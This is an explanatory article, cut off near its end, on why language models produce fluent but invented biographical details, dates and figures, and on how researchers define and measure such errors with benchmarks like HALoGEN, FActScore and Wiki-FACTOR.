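# How Language Models Invent Names, Dates and Statistics When They Continue Encyclopedia-Style Text

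## How a language model continues the opening of an encyclopedia article

A language model is a computer program that predicts text from the text before it. Given the first words of a Wikipedia-style article about a person, it can write the rest in an encyclopedia's even tone, including a birth date, a birthplace and career figures. Many of those details can be false, especially when the person is obscure or does not exist. Researchers usually call these errors "hallucination", a broad term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. The model produces false details by the same process as true ones, so explaining the errors requires first explaining that process.

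Ivo Tarnbeck is a made-up footballer, and no known player has that name. An article about him might open with "Ivo Tarnbeck (born", and a language model can continue the text from there.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a guide for newcomers, describes the usual way to build this list. Developers start with individual characters, find the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in their text, add that pair as a new entry, and repeat until the list reaches the size they want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces, so "Tarnbeck" might reach a model as "T", "arn" and "beck", depending on the vocabulary. Because the list includes individual characters, a model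 can read and write names that never occurred in its training text.

A model receives a text called the prefix, here "Ivo Tarnbeck (born", and adds a continuation. For every token in its vocabulary, the model estimates the probability that the token comes next. These probabilities add up to 1, and in practice, as Serrano and colleagues note, none of them is exactly 0. Together they form a probability distribution, and computing it is called next-token prediction. A separate step picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks an end-of-text marker or reaches a length limit. This basic procedure never revises an earlier token.

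Greedy decoding, one of two basic ways to pick the next token, takes the most probable token at every step. The same model with the same prefix should then write the same continuation each time.

Random sampling chooses each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Two runs on the same prefix can diverge at any token, even with nucleus sampling, a common variant that first discards the least likely candidates.

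The choice between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling changes the text a good deal, though neither method involves looking anything up. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) includes continuations of both kinds from a model that was very large for its time, with 530 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. One prefix was a true sentence naming shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer. With greedy decoding, the model wrote that the American Cancer Society expected more than 228,000 lung cancer diagnoses in the United States that year, then repeated that sentence again and again. With nucleus sampling, it recommended an oxygen mask as "one of the more popular treatments" and invited the reader to learn more, as a health website would.

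During training, the model predicts each token of a huge body of existing text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters to give the token that really came next a higher probability. This adjustment does not directly depend on whether the text is true. According to Serrano and colleagues, the closest a model comes to encoding a fact is in how its parameters capture which words tend to follow a partly written sequence. A widely repeated fact leaves a strong trace of this kind, but there are no facts about Ivo Tarnbeck to leave one.

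### The slots in a footballer's article

A continuation of the Tarnbeck prefix could run as follows. It is a constructed example and not the output of any particular model.

> Ivo Tarnbeck (born 14 March 1991) is a Danish professional footballer who plays as a midfielder for Viborg FF. A native of Randers, he began his senior career with Hobro IK, where he made 64 appearances and scored 9 goals.

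The clubs and the town are real. Everything the passage says about Tarnbeck is false, or at least refers to nobody, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

Each specific detail fills a slot, a place where articles of this kind regularly give a certain type of information. Wikipedia's editors have written down many of these slots. According to Wikipedia's *Manual of Style/Biography*, the first sentence should usually give the person's name, dates of birth and death, some context such as nationality, the role the person is known for and the main reason for their notability. Dates in the opening paragraph should usually include the day, month and year.

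Articles about footballers have a fuller pattern. Wikipedia's WikiProject Football, a group of volunteer editors who work on football articles, suggests a layout in *WikiProject Football/Players* and fills it in for a dummy player called Tim Tenerife Template. The layout has places for height, position, shirt number, youth clubs, senior clubs with years, appearances and goals for each club, and matches for the national team. Some of the dummy values contradict each other. Template's birthplace is Template City in the summary box, TempTown in the introduction and Temp City in the section on his early life, and he has 99 international appearances in one place and 60 in another. These contradictions don't matter to an editor who wants to copy the layout, because the values only show what kind of information goes in each slot and don't describe a real person.

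In the Tarnbeck example the birth date comes first. After "(born" the model has several plausible ways to go on. The next token may be a day of the month, as in British usage, or the name of a month, as in American usage. It may be a year on its own. It may also begin a name, because Wikipedia articles use "born" to introduce a birth name too. Suppose that the model settles on a day, and that its probabilities are 0.03 for "14", then 0.09 for "March", then 0.05 for "1991" (figures chosen for illustration, with each part of the date as a single token). The probability of the full date is their product:

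P(14 March 1991 | prefix) = P(14 | prefix) × P(March | prefix, 14) × P(1991 | prefix, 14 March) = 0.03 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.000135

The upright bar means "given". The model assigned the date a probability of about 1 in 7,400, yet the date appears in the text as a flat statement, just as it would if its probability were 0.99.

A prefix ending in "(born" makes it hard for the model to leave the date out. Wikipedia's Manual of Style recommends birth dates only where secondary sources give them, so an editor without a date would normally not write "(born". Such cases are fairly common. *Wikipedia categories ordered by number of pages* (Glench, 2018), an unofficial tally from the end of 2018, counted 887,246 articles in the category for living people and 70,369 in the one for living people with no year of birth, or about 8%. In the training text, "(born" therefore occurs mostly in articles whose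 editors had a date or a birth name, and a specific detail nearly always follows it. A model that has learned this pattern will put most of its probability on specific details.

The later slots work the same way, but some have more plausible options than others. The position is usually goalkeeper, defender, midfielder or forward, so a random pick would often be right for a real footballer. The birthplace could be any of thousands of towns, though the name and nationality make some more likely than others. Clubs have to fit the country and the period. Appearances and goals are small whole numbers within a familiar range, and a defender will usually have fewer goals than a striker.

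Each value the model writes also becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. For example, a birth year of 1991 makes a senior debut far more plausible in 2009 than in 1998, and the word "Danish" makes Danish clubs more likely. A capable model will therefore tend to write a career in which the ages, places and dates agree. This consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, because the model fits each detail to the earlier ones whether or not those were true.

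### The form of a value and the value itself

To fill in the birth date, the model has to predict that a date comes next, written as a day, a month and a year, and it has to predict which date, which is much harder. Serrano and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence about the year the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence, which "1501" completes as fluently as "1776". A model can produce a year if it knows English and how people write about history, but it needs knowledge of the event to favour the right one.

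Glench counted 45,613 articles in Wikipedia's category for football midfielders and 35,650 in the one for defenders. *Wikigender* (2022), a study of gender bias in Wikipedia's biographies, found that sport was the most common occupation among people with articles in the English edition, in data from November 2019. These figures are old, but Wikipedia clearly gives a model trained on it tens of thousands of examples of how a footballer's article opens. The birth date of one minor player may occur in only a few places in the training text, or only one, and Tarnbeck's does not occur at all.

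The best evidence that a model learns the two things separately comes from an experiment with fictional people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, wrote a program that gives each person a unique name and six attributes, including a birth date, a birthplace and an employer. To make a biography, the program picks a sentence pattern for each attribute, fills in the person's details and shuffles the sentences. No attribute follows from any other, so a model can only get one right by having learned it for that person. The name and the kind of attribute always come before the value, so predicting the value tests recall. For each person, the researchers held back some sentence patterns for testing so that a model could not pass by reciting a memorized sentence.

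They compared their models with an ideal predictor that has learned how common each value is in the population but nothing about any individual. Its average error equals the entropy of the distribution, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. If birthdays were spread evenly over 365 days, for example, the entropy would be log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that assigned probability 1 to the right day would have an error of 0.

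The models learned in three phases. Very early in training, they performed as well as the ideal predictor without knowledge of individual people. They could put a plausible date after a name, but it was almost never the right date for that person. Their score then hardly changed during a plateau whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to connect particular people with particular values only after this plateau.

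The researchers also studied attention, which a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the early phase, when the models predicted the first token of a value, they gave little weight to the person's name compared with the surrounding words that indicate the type of attribute. The weight on the name rose during the plateau. To test whether this shift mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from scratch with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns copied from the early phase made learning slower than patterns from before any training. So for a time, a model in this setting predicts the value largely from words such as "life began on" and hardly uses the name.

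The researchers trained small models (44 million parameters by default, excluding those that represent the vocabulary) on very regular text, but the three phases persisted when they varied the model's size, the number of people and the type of network. In the synthetic data, a name gives no hint about an unfamiliar person. Real articles differ in a way that bears on Tarnbeck, because a real name suggests a nationality, which in turn suggests towns and clubs. A model trained on real text can therefore guess some of an unfamiliar person's details somewhat better than by using the population average, but it still cannot infer a birthday from a name.

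### Base models and assistants

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Serrano and colleagues give GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA as examples. Given "Ivo Tarnbeck (born", a base model continues directly from those words, as in the procedure above. Later training on other kinds of data, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

People usually ask an assistant to "write a Wikipedia article about Ivo Tarnbeck" rather than giving it half a sentence to continue. But an assistant also produces its answer one token at a time, with the request and any instructions from the developer as its prefix and the article as its continuation. The request also suggests that Tarnbeck exists, since people do not usually ask for an encyclopedia article about somebody who does not. Once the assistant has written "Ivo Tarnbeck (born", it has the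 same slot to fill as the base model had, and no more information about the player unless it can search the web or consult some other source.

The assistant has more chances to avoid inventing a birth date, because it generates the bracket and the word "born" itself, whereas the base model receives them in its prompt. Before writing them, the assistant could instead open without a birth date, ask who Tarnbeck is, or reply that it has no record of such a player. Post-training can make those replies more likely.

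## What counts as an invented detail

Ivo Tarnbeck is not a real player, so any birth date an assistant gives for him is invented. An assistant that replies that it has no record of him has invented nothing. Articles about real people are harder to judge because they usually mix true details with false ones, and some of the false ones are copied from the model's training text rather than invented.

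An invented detail is a specific, checkable claim in a continuation that is false or refers to nothing real, and that the model did not copy from a false source. "He made 64 appearances for Hobro IK" is specific enough to qualify, but "He was a popular figure at the club" is too vague, since hardly any record could refute it. Specific claims about a nonexistent person such as Tarnbeck count whether they are false or, as some philosophers hold, neither true nor false.

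Some researchers object to the more common word, "hallucination". The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* describes their case for "bullshit", a philosophical term for talk that is indifferent to truth. They argue that chatbots do not try to convey information, so a false statement from one is not a failure of perception. The usual word, they say, makes the systems seem more capable than they are and suggests remedies that may not exist. An "invented" detail is one that is wrong and that no source supplied, whatever goes on inside the model, so using the term does not settle that dispute.

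### False about the world, or missing from the training data

Researchers use two rival definitions of hallucination. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large set of hallucination tests, counts any stated fact that conflicts with established knowledge or with a text in the prompt. The other definition counts any claim that nothing in the model's training data supports, even if the claim is true.

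Suppose a real but obscure footballer was born in 1991, and his birth year appears nowhere in the training data. A model gives "1991" a probability of 0.05, as it might for any player of that type, and random sampling selects it. The year is correct, so it is not a hallucination under the world-based definition. It is one under the data-based definition, because the training data supported it only through what is typical of footballers. If a fan site in the training data wrongly gives 1989 and the model repeats it, only the world-based definition counts the year as a hallucination.

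| Birth year in the continuation | False about the world? | Unsupported by the training data? | Invented detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and present in the training data | No | No | No |
| Right by a lucky guess | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong, copied from a web page | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong guess | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The world-based definition suits a reader, who wants to know whether the year is right and can look it up. However, it requires an authoritative source to check against. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that sources conflict, so they fix a single reference for each kind of test. Someone using a different reference could reach a different verdict on the same sentence.

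The data-based definition is more useful to someone trying to fix the model. Correcting the fan site would remove the copied 1989 from future training data, but it wouldn't stop the model from guessing. However, the definition is hard to apply, because companies often keep their training data secret and a claim can have good support without appearing in any document. A model trained on a player's birth date and debut date could correctly give his age on debut, even if perhaps nobody has ever written it down. It would be odd to call that a hallucination. But if valid inferences count as support, someone has to decide which inferences are valid, and that raises the question of what is true again.

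The definition requires an invented detail to be false, as the first approach does, and excludes copied errors, as the second does. It also excludes lucky guesses, although the model produces them in the same way as wrong ones. A count of invented details therefore understates how often a model guesses, and by more for some kinds of detail than for others. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, but a blind guess at a footballer's position may be right a quarter of the time or more.

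### Tracing errors to the training data

HALoGEN contains 10,923 prompts for nine tasks. Ravichander and colleagues used them to collect about 150,000 responses from 14 models, all of which are now old. Programs split each response into atomic claims, the smallest units that can be checked separately, and compared each claim with a reference. Some of these programs used language models themselves. When the researchers checked samples of these programs' verdicts by hand, they agreed with 91% of the verdicts on summaries, 92% on simplified texts and 83% on historical meetings.

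The hallucination score of a single response is

unsupported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

so a biography with 20 claims, 3 of them unsupported, scores 15%. A model's score on a task is the average over the prompts that it answered. The researchers report the share of prompts answered separately, because a model could otherwise get a good score by refusing everything difficult. The results for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, show how much the task matters.

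| Task | What a good response requires | Prompts answered | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing an article | Only facts from the article | 100% | 3% |
| Importing software packages | Packages that exist | 100% | 4% |
| Simplifying a text | Only facts from the text | 100% | 5% |
| Writing biographies | Facts that a reference supports | 95% | 13% |
| Counting and listing items | Only items that meet a condition | 100% | 63% |
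| Yes-or-no questions with reasons | The right yes or no | 100% | 86% |
| Finding references for false claims | A refusal | 48% | 33% |
| Listing more items than exist | A refusal | 39% | 65% |
| Describing impossible meetings | A denial | 0% | None to score |

Biographies are the closest of these tasks to encyclopedia articles. The prompts asked for a "bio" of each of 682 people. GPT-3.5 scored 17%, and the other twelve models scored between 33% and 69%. The 86% for yes-or-no questions is much weaker evidence about invented details in prose. The answer was "yes" to every question about prime numbers and "no" to every question about senators and flight routes, so a model that habitually gave the opposite answer would fail nearly all of them.

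Ravichander and colleagues then searched training data for the origin of the errors, which they sorted into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the data contained a false version of the fact, or a true statement that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the data contained neither, and the model over-generalized.

One error can belong to more than one type. The researchers' example is a body of text that contains both accurate news that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place his birth in Kenya.

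The origins of the errors differed from task to task. When models credited US senators with the wrong colleges, the data often contained the right college, so a missing source could not explain the mistake. In another task, the researchers paired well-known people whose lives did not overlap, such as James Watt, who died in 1819, and Friedrich Nietzsche, who was born in 1844. They examined 100 false accounts of meetings from each of three models. The two names in a pair seldom appeared in the same document, so the models were probably not repeating an existing legend.

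The names of nonexistent software packages often did appear in training data. For OLMo, a model with published training data, 28 of 73 such names appeared there. For the larger Llama 3 model, 21 of 29 did. The researchers found that some of these names had been correct in their original setting, where they referred to a file in one programmer's project, a function in a different package or a program in another language. The models had wrongly reused them as package names.

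This last group shows that an error can match text in the training data and still be an invented detail. If the source was right but the model used its words in a context where they were false, the model created the falsehood. The definition excludes only Type B errors whose source was itself false.

Of the models traced, OLMo was the only one whose developers had disclosed its training data, so the researchers searched public collections of web text as stand-ins for the Llama and GPT models' data. They looked only for facts stated outright, which leaves out anything the data implied. Finding a fact in the data also does not prove that it influenced a particular answer, and Ravichander and colleagues leave that question to future work on causes.

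### Mix-ups, old facts and fiction

In 2022 Lee and colleagues examined errors their 530-billion-parameter model made under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. One continuation credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Forman is also an American novelist who writes similar books, and the researchers classed the error as a mix-up of named entities. Another continuation described Samuel Witwer's father as a Lutheran minister, which they classed as a fabricated fact.

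Both sentences are specific and false, so both contain invented details unless the model copied them from somewhere. Lee and colleagues note that the training text included fiction and falsehoods, which may have contributed to fabrications like the one about Witwer. The mix-up is easier to miss in a quick check, because anyone who looks up Gayle Forman finds a real novelist and may stop there. The claim about Witwer's father offers no such false reassurance. But mix-ups and fabrications can be hard to tell apart. Lee and colleagues suggest that both come from wrong associations between things that appear in similar contexts in different parts of the training text. Tarnbeck's career is hard to classify because his clubs are real, but nobody could name a player whose career the model had confused with his.

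Outdated facts are a separate problem. "He plays for Viborg FF" may have been true when the training text was written but false when someone reads the continuation. Encyclopedia articles make this error likely because they describe current careers in the present tense. One way to tell an outdated claim from an invented one is to look for a date on which it was true. A total of 64 appearances is outdated if the player has since made his 65th, but it was never true if his career ended at 40. An automatic check against a current reference can miss this distinction. Ravichander and colleagues found that some of the software packages HALoGEN counted as hallucinations had existed but were now deprecated.

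A continuation can also contradict its own prefix, whether or not the continuation is true. Lee and colleagues gave their model the false opening "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol." Under greedy decoding, the model then recommended too much red meat, sugar and fat to prevent cancer. This continuation was false but consistent with the prefix, which a true correction would have contradicted.

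Tests of summarization prioritize consistency with the source. HALoGEN counts a statement in a summary as a hallucination if the article does not support it, even when the statement is correct. In a hand-checked sample of 100 such errors from the better models, 83% came from mishandling information in the article and 17% from adding something new. Requiring support from the source makes sense for a summary but cannot work for an encyclopedia continuation, which is meant to add information. Every correct birth date would count as a hallucination unless the prefix already contained it.

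Fiction is not an error when the user asks for it, which is why HALoGEN leaves out creative tasks. An account of Nietzsche meeting Watt is false as an answer to a history question but fine as a comic sketch. With an assistant, the request usually makes clear which one the user wants. A base model receives no request, so only the prefix can indicate whether the continuation should be factual, and the opening of an encyclopedia article indicates that it should.

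### Rules and memory in four fields

Some details in an article follow from others by a rule, but a model can only get arbitrary facts right by having learned them, because nothing else in the article determines them. Most specialist subjects have both kinds of detail, and a model that has learned the rules can state a false arbitrary fact and then add details that correctly follow from it.

**Biography.** If Tarnbeck had been born on 14 March 1991, a calendar would show that he was born on a Thursday and turned 18 in 2009. The birth date itself can't be worked out this way, and neither can a person's degree or a parent's occupation. *Dit computerprogramma schrijft zelf verhalen maar erg intelligent zijn die niet*, an undated Dutch article in Wynia's Week, gives an example. Its author, a writer on language, asked ChatGPT for a self-portrait. ChatGPT gave the author professorships in Utrecht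 and then Leiden, as well as a Vici grant and a Spinoza prize, two prestigious Dutch research awards. These inventions were consistent with each other, since a leading Dutch professor might hold both awards. But ChatGPT also attributed the author's book *Dageraad* to Mark Pagel and its English version, *Dawn*, to Steven Mithen. A reader who knew that these were the same book could have spotted an error without knowing who wrote it.

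**Sport.** Invented football statistics can add up correctly. Suppose a model continues an article about a made-up season in which 20 clubs play each other twice, and it gives one club 17 wins, 9 draws and 12 defeats. With three points for a win and one for a draw, the club must have played 38 matches and earned 60 points. The model can get both totals right even if every result behind them is false. Tarnbeck's totals at Hobro are also consistent, since 21, 24 and 19 appearances over three seasons make 64, and 2, 4 and 3 goals make 9. Checking the sums exposes an invention only when the totals are inconsistent, so actual scores and appearances have to come from a record of the matches. A false score of 2–1 looks ordinary because many real matches end that way.

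In chemistry, more details follow from rules than in the other fields. Caffeine's systematic name is 1,3,7-trimethylxanthine. Xanthine has the formula C₅H₄N₄O₂, and each of the three methyl groups replaces one hydrogen atom with CH₃, a net gain of one carbon and two hydrogens. Caffeine's formula is therefore C₈H₁₀N₄O₂, and adding up the atomic masses gives a molar mass of 194.19 grams per mole. A model that can follow these steps does not need to have memorized the formula or the molar mass.

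Melting points are much less predictable. Theophylline and theobromine, two close relatives of caffeine, share a formula and differ only in the position of one methyl group, yet theophylline melts at about 273 °C and theobromine at around 350 °C. If a continuation gave either one a melting point of 310 °C, the number would look reasonable to anyone who had not looked it up.

Registry numbers, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to substances, look as though they would be easier to check. Caffeine's is 58-08-2, and the last digit guards against copying errors. To test it, one multiplies the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results and keeps the final digit of the sum:

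8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 52, which ends in 2

Suppose a model wrote 58-18-4 for caffeine. The sum is 54, which ends in 4, so the number passes. It is also a real registry number, but it belongs to methyltestosterone, a synthetic hormone. The check digit can therefore rule out numbers that no substance could have, but it can't confirm that a valid number belongs to the substance named.

If a drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kilograms needs 200 milligrams. The total follows from multiplication, but the dose per kilogram has to come from evidence on that drug. Trial results also combine evidence with arithmetic. A language model might invent a trial in which 30 of 200 patients on a treatment fell ill, against 45 of 200 on a placebo, and then correctly calculate rates of 15% and 22.5% and a one-third reduction in risk.

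Claims about how common a disease is or what causes it also have to come from data. Lee and colleagues' model, using nucleus sampling, continued the false prefix about alcohol preventing cancer with the claim that more than 90% of hepatocellular carcinoma is associated with alcohol use. Alcohol does cause this cancer, which is the most common form of liver cancer, but the percentage is wrong because hepatitis B or C infection accounts for more than half of cases worldwide. The false number is easy to accept because the sentence names the right disease and a real risk factor, and is worded like a typical medical statistic.

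Medical studies of chatbots do not always count invented details. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study that classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user towards ineffective treatment or harm. That standard can include bad advice that contains no invented details, and it might exclude a wrong year for a clinical trial. The researchers designed their questions to strain the models, so the "half" in the title is not a rate for ordinary health questions.

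### Fluency as evidence

The errors in all four fields look well-formed for the same reason as Tarnbeck's birth date: a model can learn the form of a value without learning the value itself. Fluent wording would be evidence of truth only if true details came out more fluently than false ones. In terms of odds:

odds of truth given fluency = odds of truth beforehand × P(fluent | true) ÷ P(fluent | false)

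Suppose that three-quarters of a model's details on some subject are true, so the odds that a given detail is true are 3 to 1. If 99% of the true details and 99% of the false ones are fluent, a detail's fluency doesn't change those odds. Fluency is often better evidence of truth in human writing, because people who do not know a date tend to leave it out or write "around 1990". Readers who judge a language model's text the same way will trust its exact figures too much.

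In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative and had not looked at memory, so no percentage could have been right. Claude also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018, a more ordinary error because the paper does have a publication date. Illingworth noticed the invented finding at once, but observes that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked, and thought that an outsider could not have spotted the invention from the summary alone.

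Experiments with readers point the same way, though they measure somewhat different things. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found that participants rated text by people and text by language models as similarly credible, and the models' text as clearer. The credibility result held across several page designs, including one that imitated Wikipedia. It does not show how well readers would have noticed a false date in the models' text.

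In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested style against accuracy more directly. The university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Because the systems differed in both style and accuracy, users may still have cared about errors to some extent, but in this case good writing was enough to make up for them.

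Conversational style can have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less its users relied on their usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgement, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Encyclopedia articles are not conversational, so the study applies more to the assistant that delivers an article than to the article's prose. The researchers also found that tools for checking a chatbot's information can make users more sceptical.

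## How invented details are counted

Researchers count invented details in two main ways. One is to let a model write freely and check each claim against a reference. The other is to take a true sentence, write false versions of it, and see whether the model gives the true one the highest probability. In the first method, the facts tested depend on what the model writes. The second lets researchers choose the facts, but it is further from what a reader actually gets because the model generates no text.

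### Checking a biography claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for free text, which checks every claim. Lee and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method that looked for names missing from the topic's Wikipedia article. Min, Krishna and colleagues prompted three commercial systems with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of each of 183 people with Wikipedia articles, from the very famous to the very obscure. The resulting biographies contain much the same kinds of details as an encyclopedia article.

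The researchers set aside replies in which a system declined to answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, split the remaining sentences into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then looked for each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The score for one biography is its factual precision:

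factual precision = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

A system's FActScore is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write.

One sentence in the data is about Ylona Garcia, a real singer and actress. It names three television shows she supposedly appeared in and splits into eight claims.

| Atomic claim (paraphrased) | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
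| One of her programmes is *ASAP* | Supported |
| The title *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

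Four of the eight claims are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. The claims that two of the programmes are TV shows count as irrelevant because they matter only if Garcia appeared in them. The published totals for ChatGPT imply that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so these two still lower the score. Leaving them out would raise it to 4 out of 6, or 67%.

The example also shows that the score depends heavily on how the text is split into claims. Two of the supported claims are about *ASAP*, not Garcia, and the claim that she has appeared in various shows adds little to the claim that she has appeared in *ASAP*. Every claim has the same weight, so a trivial true claim can offset an invented film role.

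ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%, both without web search. PerplexityAI scored 71.5% with web search, which is surprisingly low because it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia article.

Scores fell steeply for people who are rarely mentioned in training text. ChatGPT scored 80% for the most frequently mentioned people and 16% for the least mentioned. PerplexityAI's score also fell by about half, even though it uses search.

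Precision also fell towards the end of a biography for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to begin with nationality and profession, which training text mentions often, and because an early error can lead to later ones. In a footballer's article, the appearances and goals come after the nationality and position, so they should be less reliable for both reasons. A test with one-line answers would not show how early errors lead to later ones.

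### What factual precision misses

A claim that Wikipedia does not support may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. Three turned out to be true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia article did not mention. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore made ChatGPT look somewhat less accurate than it was, though the search found no support for the other 27 claims.

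The researchers also sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims by type. Twenty conflicted with Wikipedia, either directly or because an article didn't mention something it surely would have if it were true. One biography, for instance, listed the baseball player Eric Hacker as a league's Pitcher of the Year when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. The other ten included five subjective statements and three mistakes by the annotators.

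A model can also score well by writing very little. The researchers give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession. Like HALoGEN's score, this one doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside it. In a later automated test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 answered slightly more often and made about 61 claims per biography, compared with 37 for ChatGPT.

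Newer measures add a penalty for short text. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines factual recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a maximum of 1. The combined measure, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose K is 32. A cautious model makes 5 claims, all supported, so its precision is 1, its recall is 5/32 and its F1@K is 0.27. Another model makes 40 claims, of which 32 are supported, so its precision is only 0.8, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.89. The second biography contains eight unsupported claims, however, so a reader who cares most about avoiding false details might still prefer the first. Repetition can also inflate precision. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) notes that a model could raise a plain accuracy score by repeating one correct fact.

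Vague text causes a different problem, because it contains little to check. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore extracts claims in a way that is specific to biographies, and a later method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Vague sentences therefore don't affect the score, but a model that writes only vague sentences will have almost no claims to score.

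Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia article and gives them to a language model with the claim and the question "True or False?". With ChatGPT as the judge, the average score for ChatGPT's own biographies was 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers. A smaller model combined with a second statistical test gave 58.7%. Yet ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims. Most of its mistakes were accepting false claims, which raised the average, while the smaller model's mistakes largely cancelled out. An accurate average therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular claim, such as a birth date, was judged correctly.

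Some checkers also accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although his Wikipedia article describes him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between names and nationalities. A model writing Oboh's biography could easily make the same mistake, which the checker would then approve.

Recent checkers read more of the evidence. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, criticize an earlier tool, SAFE, for relying on the short extracts in Google's search results, which may omit the passage needed to check a claim. Their checker opens the full source, including PDFs. In a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, while SAFE agreed on 81.8%. Two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

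### Comparing a true continuation with false ones

Even a perfect checker can judge only what the model wrote. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues argue in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) that this favours common facts, because a model tends to write what it assigns the highest probability. If a generated biography omits a player's second club, the checker can't test whether the model would have named it correctly. Their alternative, FACTOR, tests facts selected in advance.

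The Wikipedia version, Wiki-FACTOR, has 2,994 examples. Each one uses a sentence from a Wikipedia article as the true continuation and all the text before it as the prefix. InstructGPT wrote false variants with as few changes as possible, and programs removed those that did not contradict the original or were noticeably less fluent, leaving three for each example. The researchers use one example to illustrate five types of error. Its prefix describes how a man named Donne became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. In the true continuation, he finished his term and became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985.

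| Error type | What the false continuation changes |
|---|---|
| Entity | He becomes Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands, not Chief Justice |
| Predicate | He declines the position of Chief Justice |
| Circumstance | The year is 1987 |
| Coreference | "She" and "her" replace "he" and "his" |
| Link | He becomes Chief Justice before completing his term, not after |

In a hand-checked sample, 97.6% of the variants were false. About one in eight was not self-consistent, so a model might reject it without knowing the fact. Only 24% changed a circumstance such as a time or place, so a Wiki-FACTOR score only partly measures how well a model knows dates.

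The model does not write anything in this test. Researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four continuations and adjust for length:

score = log P(continuation | prefix) ÷ number of tokens in the continuation

The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. Each term is zero or negative, so longer sentences usually have lower totals. Suppose the true continuation has 24 tokens and a total of −45.6, while a false one has 20 tokens and a total of −40. The false one has the higher total, but the true one has the higher average per token (−1.9 versus −2.0). The model passes an example if the true continuation has the highest average of the four.

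Random choice would give 25%. The best model in the 2023 study, GPT-NeoX-20B, reached 58.0%. These were base models whose training data did not include the test articles. A current model may well have been trained on those articles, so it could pass because it had memorized the exact sentence.

Muhlgay and colleagues also compared the scores with perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

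perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

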